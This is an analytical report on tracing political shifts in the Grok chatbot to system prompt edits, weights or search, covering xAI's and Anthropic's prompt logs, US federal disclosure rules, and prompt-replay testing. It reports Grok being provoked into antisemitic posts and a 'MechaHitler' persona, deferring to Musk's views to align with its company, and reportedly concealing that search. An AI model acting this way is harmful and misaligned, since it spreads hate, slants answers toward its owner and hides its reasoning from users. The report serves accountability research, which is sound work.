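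A match in timing between a prompt edit and a shift in answers is stronger evidence when the tester can date the shift precisely. Suppose a company edits its prompt on 10 days in every 100, at random. If the tester can date the shift to one day, the chance that an unrelated edit falls on that day is 10%. If the tester can date it only to a week, the chance of at least one unrelated edit in that week is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, so the match is very weak evidence. If the answers also change back on a particular day, the chance that unrelated edits fall on both days is about 1%. Real companies edit in bursts around launches and scandals, so the true chances of coincidence would be higher.

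A tester can also compare the answers that changed with what the edit said. The February line concerned sources that accused two men of spreading misinformation, so it should have changed answers about who spreads misinformation but not answers about tax rates. If the tax answers had also changed that week, the tester would need another explanation for them.

Here is what outsiders could line up for the two episodes.

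| | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Time of the edit** | unknown | 14 May, about 3:15 a.m., according to xAI |
| **Changed answers** | reported by 23 February | for several hours on 14 May |
| **Time of the reversal** | soon after users complained | not given |
| **Text of the edit** | posted by users, confirmed by xAI | known only from Grok's own recital |

The one exact time in the table is uncertain by an hour. xAI gave it in Pacific Standard Time, but California is on daylight time in May, so the edit may have happened at 3:15 or 4:15 local time. The difference would matter when comparing the time of the edit with that of the first odd reply. The February episode is a bigger problem because later accounts put it in the wrong year. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) dates it to 2024, and AI Futures Project, writing in 2025, says it happened "last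 year".

The evidence that prompt edits caused both incidents is strong, mainly because xAI confirmed the edits and the odd behaviour ended quickly. Neither confirmation came from a public record, since xAI opened its prompt repository only after it had reversed the May edit.

### What a published prompt can miss

A match in timing does not prove that the edit caused the shift. A company may release new weights, adjust a filter and edit the prompt on the same day, and only the prompt edit leaves a public trace. The shift may also have come first, because companies edit prompts to repair answers that have already changed. Willison (2025) matched xAI's July 2025 announcement of fixes to Grok 4 with particular commits, which xAI had made in response to the problem.

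A product can also run on several prompts. By November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute, xAI's repository held separate prompts for Grok 4 on the website and X, Grok 3, a feature that explains posts, and the bot that replies on X, plus a prefix that xAI adds to API requests. The May edit was to the reply bot's prompt, so someone who tested Grok on its website that morning could have found nothing wrong and wrongly concluded that the screenshots were fake. Grok's personas have their own instructions. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes a romantic companion, a therapist and a character instructed to convince users that a secret global cabal runs the world. Anyone who reports a political score for "Grok" needs to state which of these they tested.

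xAI publishes its prompt as a template. In the excerpt in AI Futures Project's essay, the software includes a line about searching the web only if search is on, and lines about memory only if memory is on. Two users can therefore get different prompts from the same file on the same day. A tester who replays the file has to choose the settings and report them.

The model can also receive text that is not in the published file. AI Futures Project mentions a suggestion that the South Africa instruction came in through a peripheral tool, in which case a public system prompt would not have exposed it. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the February line dealt with search results. In July 2025 xAI blamed a piece of prompt text for another Grok failure, but Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, could not find that text in the published history.

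He also pointed out that xAI updated the repository by hand, and recommended that it publish each prompt automatically when it goes live. Because the uploads were manual, a commit's date may be later than the date the prompt took effect. If users notice a shift on Monday and the commit appears on Thursday, the edit may have come before the shift, or it may have been made afterward to correct it. Some statistical tests can check whether a known prompt is in use, but they require many queries at the right time.

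AI Futures Project argues that the crude abuses so far came through the prompt because training takes weeks or months, which suits a passing whim badly. A company with a long-term plan to influence opinion could train the slant into the model, which would be subtler and would avoid any rule about prompts. AI Futures Project therefore asks companies to publish both the prompt and the document that sets out the values they train for, often called a *model spec*. A company might still publish one text and use another, but AI Futures Project responds that regulators and investors punish outright lies more harshly than silence, and that the law should protect employees who report such lies. This may deter fraud, but it does not help much with carelessness, which can also leave a repository incomplete.

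A shift in opinions with no recorded prompt edit points to the weights, search or another part of the product only if the record is complete and current. If the record has gaps, a tester can conclude almost nothing from the lack of a recorded edit, because an unrecorded one could have caused the shift.

### How xAI has kept its repository, and how Anthropic keeps its log

xAI's upkeep was good enough in the first months to be useful. Future of Life Institute credited the company in November 2025 with regularly releasing the full text across its products. It found no such disclosure for the main systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. For ChatGPT and Gemini, in other words, outsiders had no official record of edits to line up with anything.

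In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed updates to other repositories that month but no change to the prompts since 18 November 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated one day before that last change, reports safety tests of the model with the "production system prompt". The Coders Blog's *Grok 4.3* (2026) dates the beta of Grok 4.3 to 17 April 2026 and its API access to 1 May, so everything in the prompt repository predates that release.

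Given how often AI companies revise their prompts, it is much more likely that xAI stopped publishing them than that it left every prompt untouched for ten months and carried the old text over to a new model. Either way, a tester who noticed a political shift in Grok in the summer of 2026 could not use the repository to rule a prompt edit in or out. Testers can still run the 2025 prompts it preserves through the API.

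In May 2025, xAI also promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and outsiders know even less about that part of the pledge. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July, a congressional group asked the company which checks and measures it had put in place (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

Anthropic has maintained its system prompt log since August 2024 and keeps old versions online next to current ones. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes the log as of September 2026, when it had a page of dated entries for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has an original prompt from 15 October 2025 and a revised one from 18 January 2026. Anthropic changed the prompt for Claude Opus 4 twice without releasing a new model version. Such cases suit the timing method best because the company publicly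 reports that it changed the instructions without changing the model.

Anthropic doesn't provide line-by-line comparisons, so Willison built a repository that does. A program checks Anthropic's pages once a day, and each version appears in the history under its original date. The comparison for the new Fable 5.1 model showed a long added passage forbidding Claude to reproduce song lyrics. It appeared days after news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence, and he is probably right, but the dates alone don't prove that the lawsuit prompted the change.

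The log also covers politics. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, dated 9 November 2026, includes a section on even-handedness, with instructions to treat all politicians and parties with the same willingness, effort and tone, and not to volunteer arguments for or against a candidate when someone only asks who the candidate is. If Claude's descriptions of candidates became blander one week, a tester could check the log to see whether the second instruction was new.

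Anthropic still publishes only part of what Claude receives. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company posts one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. This limits its use for election research, since Claude searched the web on more than nine in ten election prompts in Anthropic's own midterm tests. Willison found that the published text omits instructions for tools and features, including memory and web search, and the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's products for programming and office work. The Opus 5 prompt names six kinds of reminder that Anthropic may send during a conversation, including one it adds to the user's own message, but does not give their wording.

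A tester can replay Anthropic's published prompts with some confidence about which model each was for and when it applied, though the model may have received other input too. For xAI's prompts, a tester can have that confidence only until November 2025.

### Prompt disclosure in US federal purchasing

The US government began to treat the system prompt as a form of disclosure two months after xAI's promise. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which governs the language models that federal agencies buy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ...".

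Under the exception, the order told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to let vendors meet this principle by disclosing the model's "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". Because of the word "or", a vendor could comply without disclosing its prompt. The same clause told OMB to avoid requiring "specific model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable". This largely protects weights from disclosure, though "where practicable" leaves room for OMB to require them.

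One of the order's examples is an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, which matches the 2024 Gemini incident. The order says the model "was trained" to put diversity requirements first. An AI Futures Project essay instead blames a line in Gemini's prompt, while Google mentioned only "tuning". Publishing the prompt would have revealed the problem at once if the essay is right about the cause, but not if the order is right.

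OMB's guidance came on 11 December 2025 in a memorandum from its director, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It sets two levels of disclosure. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for

- an acceptable use policy
- summary documents about the model, system or data, often called *cards*
- resources for users, such as tutorials and guides
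- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

The system prompt appears only at the memo's second, "enhanced" level, which an agency may choose if it needs more assurance for its planned use. At that level, the agency can ask about "system-level prompts that provide natural language instructions to the model", especially on how the model should respond when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also ask which outputs the filters restrict, how the vendor tested for bias, and whether a reseller has added its own system prompt, filters or further training. The memo therefore covers most of the parts that can cause a political shift, but agencies can choose whether to ask about most of them. Vought repeats the order's position that agencies should, "where practicable", avoid compelling vendors to hand over model weights.

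Keeping model weights out of the documents is only a limited obstacle to locating a shift, because no one could read a political position from the numbers alone. Permission to run the old and new versions of the model with each other's prompts would be more useful, but the memo does not require vendors to keep old versions available. At the enhanced level, it does list evaluation tools that let an agency compare outputs across models, and an agency could use these for the test if a vendor offered dated versions.

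The rules also do not create a public record like Anthropic's or, for a time, xAI's. Vendors give the documents to the purchasing agency, which need not publish them. The government's version of an assistant may also run on different instructions from the consumer version. Disclosing a prompt when the contract is signed does little to reveal an edit made six months later. The memo addresses this only in a footnote, which suggests that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when vendors add new features or components.

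Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory rules for its own contracts, including those of the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The OMB memo exempts national security systems and does not bind agencies that use free open-source models, although OMB tells them to check such models before use. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

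## July 2025: one Grok failure traced to prompt lines, another with no such line

Grok failed twice more within a week in July 2025. On 8 July its account on X praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic stereotypes, and xAI blamed old instructions that a code update had added to the bot's prompt. Two days later, users found that the new Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering contested questions, although nothing in its visible prompt told it to. xAI's public prompt repository was about eight weeks old by then, so outsiders could compare both failures with an official text.

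### From Musk's complaint to the edits of 6 July

In June, Grok told a user that recent right-wing political violence had been more common than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". He then promised, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025), a version of Grok that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. Czopek found that many of the replies were false, including one claiming that secondhand smoke exposure isn't real. Musk was describing a change to the weights, but the change that outsiders could see, made two weeks later, was to the prompt.

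On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, xAI added several lines to its published prompts. These included an instruction to look for diverse sources on current events and "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and another not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if there was good evidence for them.

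Users soon complained that Grok's ordinary political answers had moved right. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a reply that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new instructions, which he considered more aggressive than the May version. The New York Times later measured how Grok's answers to 41 questions had changed. By 11 July, more than half had moved further right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

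The dates don't fit Hansen's explanation perfectly. Grok had already repeated an antisemitic stereotype about Hollywood executives before xAI published the new lines. In the same few days it blamed cuts by Musk and President Trump for deaths in the Texas floods, so its answers did not all shift in one direction. Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, quotes a user who saw the reply about Democrats and said that the published prompts hadn't changed. xAI may have started using the new lines before it uploaded them, or it may have retrained the model, as Musk's announcement could suggest. Mowshowitz also considers a change in how Grok selected its sources, because the reply relied so heavily on a single organisation.

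The 6 July edit apparently also removed text. Wyatt Walls, who experiments with language models and is quoted by Mowshowitz, noticed that xAI had deleted lines about being cautious with X posts and search results. The reply bot's May prompt, which Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reprints, instructed it to treat its research as "a first-pass internet search" and said that the results "are NOT your beliefs". If Walls meant this passage, the bot had lost its main instruction to treat X posts with caution. Most coverage focused on the lines xAI added, and a reader who looks only at the new version of a prompt won't notice a deletion.

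### The posts of 8 July

Here are the main events, in Pacific time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **Fri 4 July** | Musk announces an improved Grok |
| **Sun 6 July, 4:01 p.m.** | xAI publishes the new prompt lines |
| **Mon 7 July, about 11 p.m.** | a code update changes the reply bot's instructions, according to xAI |
| **Tue 8 July, morning** | xAI staff notice the offensive replies |
| **Tue 8 July, 3:13 p.m.** | xAI disables the bot |
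| **Tue 8 July, night** | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt |
| **Wed 9 July** | Musk blames excessive compliance; xAI launches Grok 4 that night |
| **Sat 12 July** | xAI blames the code update |

Outsiders can partly check the time xAI gave for the code update. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video with a published transcript, traces the first odd replies to Tuesday morning, when Grok answered Polish users' political questions with crude insults. On Monday, it had answered similar questions neutrally and factually. 11 p.m. in California is 8 a.m. in Poland, so the Polish replies fit xAI's account. A batch of such replies from 6 a.m. Polish time would have contradicted it.

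At about 8 a.m. Pacific time, a troll account with an invented Jewish-sounding name posted a message celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. Screenshots of Grok's antisemitic comments about the account spread quickly, and other users tried to see what else they could get it to write. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character.

The screenshots are poor evidence of how often Grok wrote such things. Mowshowitz notes that people selected the worst examples, and that a message to Grok can contain instructions that don't appear in a screenshot. Grok was also inconsistent. According to 80,000 Hours, it praised Hitler when baited, then called him a genocidal monster in a follow-up. The bot became much easier to provoke, but nobody outside xAI could measure how much easier.

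On Tuesday night xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line, and many people took this as an admission. Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* cites Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who suggested the line may have caused the posts. He also noted that other recent changes to the prompt remained.

### xAI's explanation of 12 July

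xAI's own explanation was different. In a statement that the page *groks instructies* reprints in full, the company blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot". The update had appended a set of deprecated (that is, retired) instructions to the bot's prompt. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok" and said that no other service using its models was affected.

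The appended text contained eleven instructions. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post or admitting to a guess. One told the bot that it was a "maximally based" AI, and "based" is slang for being unapologetically yourself that the far right has adopted. xAI said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the instructions responsible, and it named three "operative lines". They told the bot

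- that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply
- to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

According to xAI, these lines led the bot to ignore its "core values" to give engaging answers, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had shown in a thread. This is plausible: when a user writes something hateful, the bot follows the prompt's instruction to match the tone, and its reply becomes part of the thread, which makes the next reply worse.

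An ablation is the right test for this question, and xAI was much better placed to run one than anyone else because it had the weights, the full prompt and the original threads. But it published no numbers, so we don't know how many threads it replayed or how often the offensive replies disappeared when it removed each line.

We also don't know whether xAI removed the lines one at a time or in combination. If either of two lines is enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one changes nothing, so single removals would wrongly suggest that neither line matters. If the behaviour needs all three lines, removing any one stops it, and each would wrongly look like the sole cause. xAI mentions "multiple ablations", which may mean that it tested combinations, but the statement doesn't describe the test design.

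xAI's tests before the incident would not have caught the problem. The company says it first evaluates a new model, then connects it to the reply bot and tests the two together, with the bot's special prompt, against the kinds of people who use X. The 7 July update came after these tests and changed the prompt through the surrounding code.

### Checking the named lines against the public repository

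xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts, so the appended instructions should have left some trace if they had been in use since then. The following table compares the relevant ones with the prompts that xAI published in mid-May.

| Appended instruction | In the public prompts of May 2025? |
|---|---|
| **Not afraid to offend** (named by xAI) | no |
| **Reflect the tone of the post** (named by xAI) | no |
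| **Reply like a human, keep it engaging** (named by xAI) | no |
| **Be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority and media** | yes, in the reply bot's prompt |
| **Avoid stating the obvious** | yes, in the prompt for a feature that explains posts |
| **Be "maximally based"** | no, but the post-explaining prompt asks for "based insights" |

None of the three lines that xAI blamed is in the May prompts. Willison also searched the repository's later history for the line about offending people and did not find it.

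This does not show that xAI invented the lines. It called them deprecated, and the repository only goes back to May 2025, so a prompt that xAI retired in the spring would never have appeared there. The overlaps support this reading, since they suggest that the appended text and the published prompts both came from an earlier prompt. The text may instead have been a draft that xAI never used, and 80,000 Hours describes it as a shelved version. Either way, a tester who checked the repository every hour on 8 July would have seen only Sunday's edit, and would probably have blamed the wrong line.

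The "extremely skeptical" line is a less likely cause than the other instructions among the eleven, because it was also in the reply bot's May prompt and Grok did not start praising Hitler that month. The line may still have made the July failure worse in combination with the others.

### The "politically incorrect" line after 8 July

xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from one prompt, but the instruction turned up in others within days. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked Grok 4 for its system prompt shortly after its launch and found the same instruction there. He was surprised, because xAI had apparently just taken it out of Grok 3's prompt in response to the scandal. After the apology, xAI published a new prompt with a stricter version. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes it as allowing politically incorrect claims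 if they rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the original wording still in the public Grok 4 prompt after xAI's next round of edits, on 15 July.

The line remained in Grok 4's prompt, which is fairly good evidence that it was not enough to cause the posts by itself. If it had been, xAI should have identified it in its ablations and would have had a strong reason to leave it out. The timing also supports this, since xAI published the line about 31 hours before the code update and the Polish users were still getting neutral answers on Monday.

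This argument has three weaknesses. Grok 4 had new weights, so a line that was harmless there could have been harmful with the old ones. The context also differed, because a private chat with Grok 4 doesn't start with a thread full of slurs. Finally, the line in the new prompt is stricter, which makes it a different instruction, and xAI published it together with other safeguards.

The line may also have contributed without being sufficient by itself. On 8 July the bot probably had both Sunday's line about politically incorrect claims and the appended line about offending people who are politically correct, which encouraged similar behavior. Together, they could have had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. xAI reported only on the appended lines and did not say what happened when it kept those and removed Sunday's.

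The new prompt also let Grok ignore a user's restrictions when a subjective political question forces "a certain format or partisan response". Political questionnaires force a format when they demand "agree" or "disagree". A tester who ran the same questionnaire before and after the prompt changed could therefore see more refusals to choose, and a different score, even if Grok's answers to open questions had stayed the same.

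### Did the weights make Grok too compliant?

xAI's first statement, on the evening of 8 July, pointed towards training. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that the company said its users' feedback let it "quickly identify and update the model". In his first explanation, on 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", which also sounds like a fault in training. He did not mention old instructions. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* also quotes a later post in which he blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate the bot.

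Some outside experts also suspected a change to the model's weights. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that a shift in training "would more likely explain this than a system prompt". He said in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that relying on one prompt line alone to restrain Grok would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. He reasoned that a careful company prevents hateful output through training or a separate detector.

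Mowshowitz, writing on 9 July, was "very confident" that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything similar, and his default explanation was further training. He was predicting from experience and reported no experiment. He and Messing were also judging the only suspicious line that was public at the time, and had not seen the appended instructions, which are much stronger.

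Mowshowitz reported that only the public bot had gone wrong, while the Grok that users reach through a private tab behaved normally. xAI later said the same about its other services. If the public bot and the private Grok ran on the same weights, retraining alone can't explain why only the public bot failed.

However, Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* relays Walls's suspicion that xAI had quietly connected the reply bot to Grok 4 before the official launch. His evidence was that the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to have an unusual tendency to consult Musk's opinions. The inference is clever but weakly supported, since a single strange reply could have many causes, including the old prompt. If Walls was right, we could learn nothing about the weights by comparing the public and private versions.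 On 8 July Grok itself blamed "an earlier model iteration", but a model can't reliably identify its own version.

The two explanations can both be true. xAI claims that Grok's rate of hateful replies was much higher with the appended instructions than without them. Mowshowitz's prediction, applied to those instructions, is that they would hardly raise the rate in a model that resists provocation better. If both are right, the instructions caused Grok's overnight change, which was so large because of Grok's weights.

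xAI's phrase "independent of the underlying language model" is therefore true in a narrow sense but misleading in a broader one. If the weights stayed the same on 7 July, they did not cause the overnight change, but they could still have made Grok unusually easy to steer. Musk seems to have thought so. According to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), he complained over the weekend after the apology that his attempts to make Grok less left-wing too easily sent it to the opposite extreme. A stray code path would not account for the general instability he described.

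80,000 Hours suggests that if Grok searched current posts on X while writing its replies, it would have found its own viral posts, which could have reinforced the persona. Grok could then have got worse between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. without any further change to the prompt or the weights. Nobody outside xAI knows enough about the bot to confirm this.

xAI's account is the best explanation for the sudden change on the night of 7 July. The timing fits, the instructions match the style of the replies, and the company had the means to test them. But it can't explain the stereotype about Hollywood, which Grok posted before the update. Whatever produced that reply was already present over the weekend, and xAI's statement did not address it.

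An outside tester could have settled part of this by sending the same threads to Grok 3 and to a competitor's model, with and without the eleven instructions. The appended text was public from 12 July, and xAI sold API access to Grok 3. A bare question would not be a fair test, because the instructions that xAI blamed depend on the tone of earlier posts. Reconstructing the threads would have been difficult, because xAI had deleted many of Grok's replies.

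### Grok 4 searches for Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 on the night of 9 July. The next day Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, showed that when he asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of the 64 citations it provided were about Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

Willison paid $22.50 for an account and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok 4 "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" and told it to answer in one word. Its visible reasoning included a note that the topic was controversial. The model then searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and the model answered "Israel".

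Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) says that in TechCrunch's tests, Grok 4 also looked for Musk's views on immigration and abortion. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that it did not look for his views when someone asked for the best type of mango.

Grok 4 did not always search for Musk's statements, even on contested questions. Willison cites another user who asked the same question and got "Palestine", after the model had searched for Grok's own earlier statements instead. Grok 4 also responded differently when Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support". It ran five searches and produced a long comparison with a table instead of the requested one-word answer.

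This could be a problem for anyone tracking Grok's opinions. A questionnaire that addresses the model as "you" might partly measure what Musk has posted lately, while one that asks what people should think might not. If the answers follow Musk's posts, they can change when he changes his mind, even if the weights and prompt stay the same.

### What the visible prompt did and did not contain

Willison first thought that the system prompt included an instruction to take Musk's views into account. He asked Grok 4 for its system prompt and search tool instructions, and found no mention of Musk in either. The prompt did include an instruction to answer controversial queries by searching for sources that represent "all parties/stakeholders", which is nearly the opposite of checking only Musk's account.

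It is harder to verify that a prompt lacks a line than that it contains one. But Grok's prompt allowed it to reveal its instructions to users who asked, and Willison took this as a sign that xAI was not trying to hide them. His best guess was that the model "knows" it is Grok, built by xAI, and that Musk owns xAI, so its reasoning often leads it to Musk's opinion when someone asks for its own. He thought there was a good chance that this was unintended.

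Techdirt drew the opposite conclusion and called the behaviour "deliberate deception", partly because the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had noticed Grok trying to conceal the search. Willison's evidence is about where the behaviour came from and can't show whether anyone intended it. The visible prompt would look the same whether xAI had rewarded the model during training for answers that agree with Musk or the habit had arisen by accident.

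The prompt never mentions Musk and contains no explicit order to look up his views, but its wording could still have contributed to the searches. It opens by telling the model that it is "Grok 4" and that xAI built it, which is the first step in Willison's explanation. Max Read points instead to the word "stakeholders". Some of Grok 4's reasoning seemed to treat Musk as one of the stakeholders whose views it should represent. Reading the prompt can't settle whether either phrase matters, but an ablation could test both ideas by removing the opening line or replacing "stakeholders", then counting how often the model still searches for Musk.

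### xAI's explanation and the patch of 15 July

On 13 July a developer's comment appeared in Grok's published prompt. It said that taking preferences from the public statements of Grok's developers, Musk in particular, was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". It also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so xAI itself attributed the fault to the weights.

Two days later xAI confirmed Willison's guess almost exactly. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, but that as a product of xAI it should find out what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI changed the prompt the same day. The new line required answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

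xAI fixed a related problem at the same time. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found the jokes about the previous week, and answered "MechaHitler". Someone who saw that reply might have concluded that the hateful persona had survived in the weights, and that xAI's explanation of 12 July was false. In fact the name came from search results. xAI told the model to trust what it already knew about its identity and not to search in such cases, and later added the words "even when asked". The addition suggests that the first wording had not fully worked, though it may have been a precaution.

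### A prompt edit can suppress a behaviour the prompt did not cause

On 15 July, xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt against relying on Musk's beliefs, because changing the prompt was the quicker repair. The searches for his views should have become rarer at the same time. A tester who saw the edit in the repository's history but missed the developer's comment of 13 July could therefore wrongly conclude that the prompt had caused the searches. Companies often choose where to repair a fault based on speed and cost, so the location of a repair is weak evidence of where the fault arose.

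To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose Grok 4 searches for Musk's views on 50% of contested questions with no system prompt, 60% with the 10 July prompt, and 5% with the 15 July prompt.

| System prompt | Searches for Musk's views |
|---|---|
| **None** | 50% |
| **10 July** | 60% |
| **15 July** | 5% |

The patch lowers the rate by 55 percentage points, from 60% to 5%, which measures how well the repair works. The original prompt had contributed only 10 points to the problem, raising the rate from 50% to 60%. To calculate that contribution, a tester needs the top row, which the repository can't provide. The model must also have access to search in every row, because a plain API call without it would show no searches and make it seem that the weights weren't responsible.

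Under the counterfactual definition of cause, the edit caused a shift on 15 July, since Grok would have kept searching for Musk without it. That doesn't mean the old prompt caused the earlier searches. The distinction would matter if xAI removed the added line and the searches returned the same day. The timing would suggest that the prompt caused them, but the edit would only have exposed a tendency that was already in the weights.

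The kind of edit a developer makes is therefore a useful clue to the cause. If a developer deletes an instruction that asks for a behaviour and the behaviour stops, the instruction was probably part of the cause, provided nothing else changed. Stopping the behaviour by adding an instruction against it shows only that the model follows the new instruction. xAI did both when it repaired the reply bot. It deleted the appended instructions, but it also rewrote the surrounding code, issued a new prompt with fresh safeguards and said it had begun blocking hate speech before Grok posted. Outsiders saw the effects of all these changes together when the bot came back, so they could not tell which one had improved its behaviour.

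The patch also makes it harder to find out whether xAI ever fixed the model as promised. With the line about Musk in place, a retrained Grok and an unchanged one could look the same to users. A tester would have to run the later model with search on and the line removed, and ask it again whom it supports.

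## September 2025: old prompts replayed through the API, and the model tested without one

By the summer of 2025, anyone could download Grok's recent system prompts from xAI's public repository and buy access to Grok's models through the API. The New York Times used both in an article published in early September, which measured how xAI's prompt edits changed Grok's answers to a fixed set of political questions. Earlier accounts had mostly relied on screenshots and matching dates. According to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), the article was titled "How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image" and examined thousands of answers.

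### How prompt replay works

The Times took 41 political questions from NORC at the University of Chicago, a survey research organisation. Times reporters sent them to Grok through the API with system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder. They then evaluated the answers' political position and compared it across prompts. This method, *prompt replay*, runs one fixed model with system prompts from different dates to see what the prompt edits alone change.

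A tester first collects the dated versions of the prompt and chooses one model. Each request contains one version as the system prompt and one question as the user message. Every question should start a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The tester repeats each combination several times to allow for ordinary variation in the answers. Someone then scores all the answers by the same rule, ideally without knowing which prompt produced each one.

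The published accounts mention Grok prompts from 16 May and 6, 8, 11 and 15 July, as well as a version with no prompt. Asking 41 questions once in each of these six conditions gives 246 answers. If the Times collected 2,000 answers in this way, it asked each question about eight times per condition.

Replay is useful because it doesn't require anyone to have recorded the old answers. If a researcher had questioned Grok in May and again in July, the differences between the answers would have reflected every change xAI made in between, including new weights and filters, along with any change in the news. With replay, the tester can run the May and July prompts within the same hour and in random order, so that daily variation in the model's performance isn't mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

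The method works only if the tester has the prompt that was in use at the time. xAI's public repository began in mid-May, so it does not include the February line about Musk and Trump or the instruction about South Africa. It also lacks most of the old instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts of 8 July. To recreate the bot that called itself MechaHitler, a tester would need to add the text xAI released on 12 July to the public prompt for 8 July.

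### What moved right and what moved left

FlowingData repeats the main result. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about the government or the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions "had moved to the left", mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports the same shifts and adds that the gap between Grok's positions on different subjects had grown.

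The Decoder's summary describes the social answers as "still" leaning left, which is different from saying they moved left. The direction an answer moved doesn't determine which side of centre it ends up on. If the social answers had stayed on the left, the natural explanation would be that the new instructions failed to override the model's training. If they moved left while the model stayed fixed, the new prompt moved them, presumably against xAI's wishes.

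These counts give the direction of each change but not its size. "More than half" of 41 is at least 21, and "about a third" is about 14. If each answer were equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about 31% of the time. Even if all the remaining answers had moved right, making the split 27 to 14, the figure would be about 6%. Repeated answers to each question provide better evidence, because they show whether an answer moved by more than its usual variation. The split by subject, with economic answers moving one way and social answers the other, is also hard to explain as noise.

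Grok did not move steadily to the right between May and July. The table below combines the dated changes and answers from the published accounts.

| Prompt version | Change to the prompt | Reported answers |
|---|---|---|
| **16 May** | earliest version mentioned | Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics" |
| **6 July** | lines added, including the one on "politically incorrect" claims | Grok said the left "has been associated with more violent incidents" |
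| **8 July** | "politically incorrect" line deleted | Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite" |
| **11 July** | told not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as mainstream media | Grok called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two |

On 15 July, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

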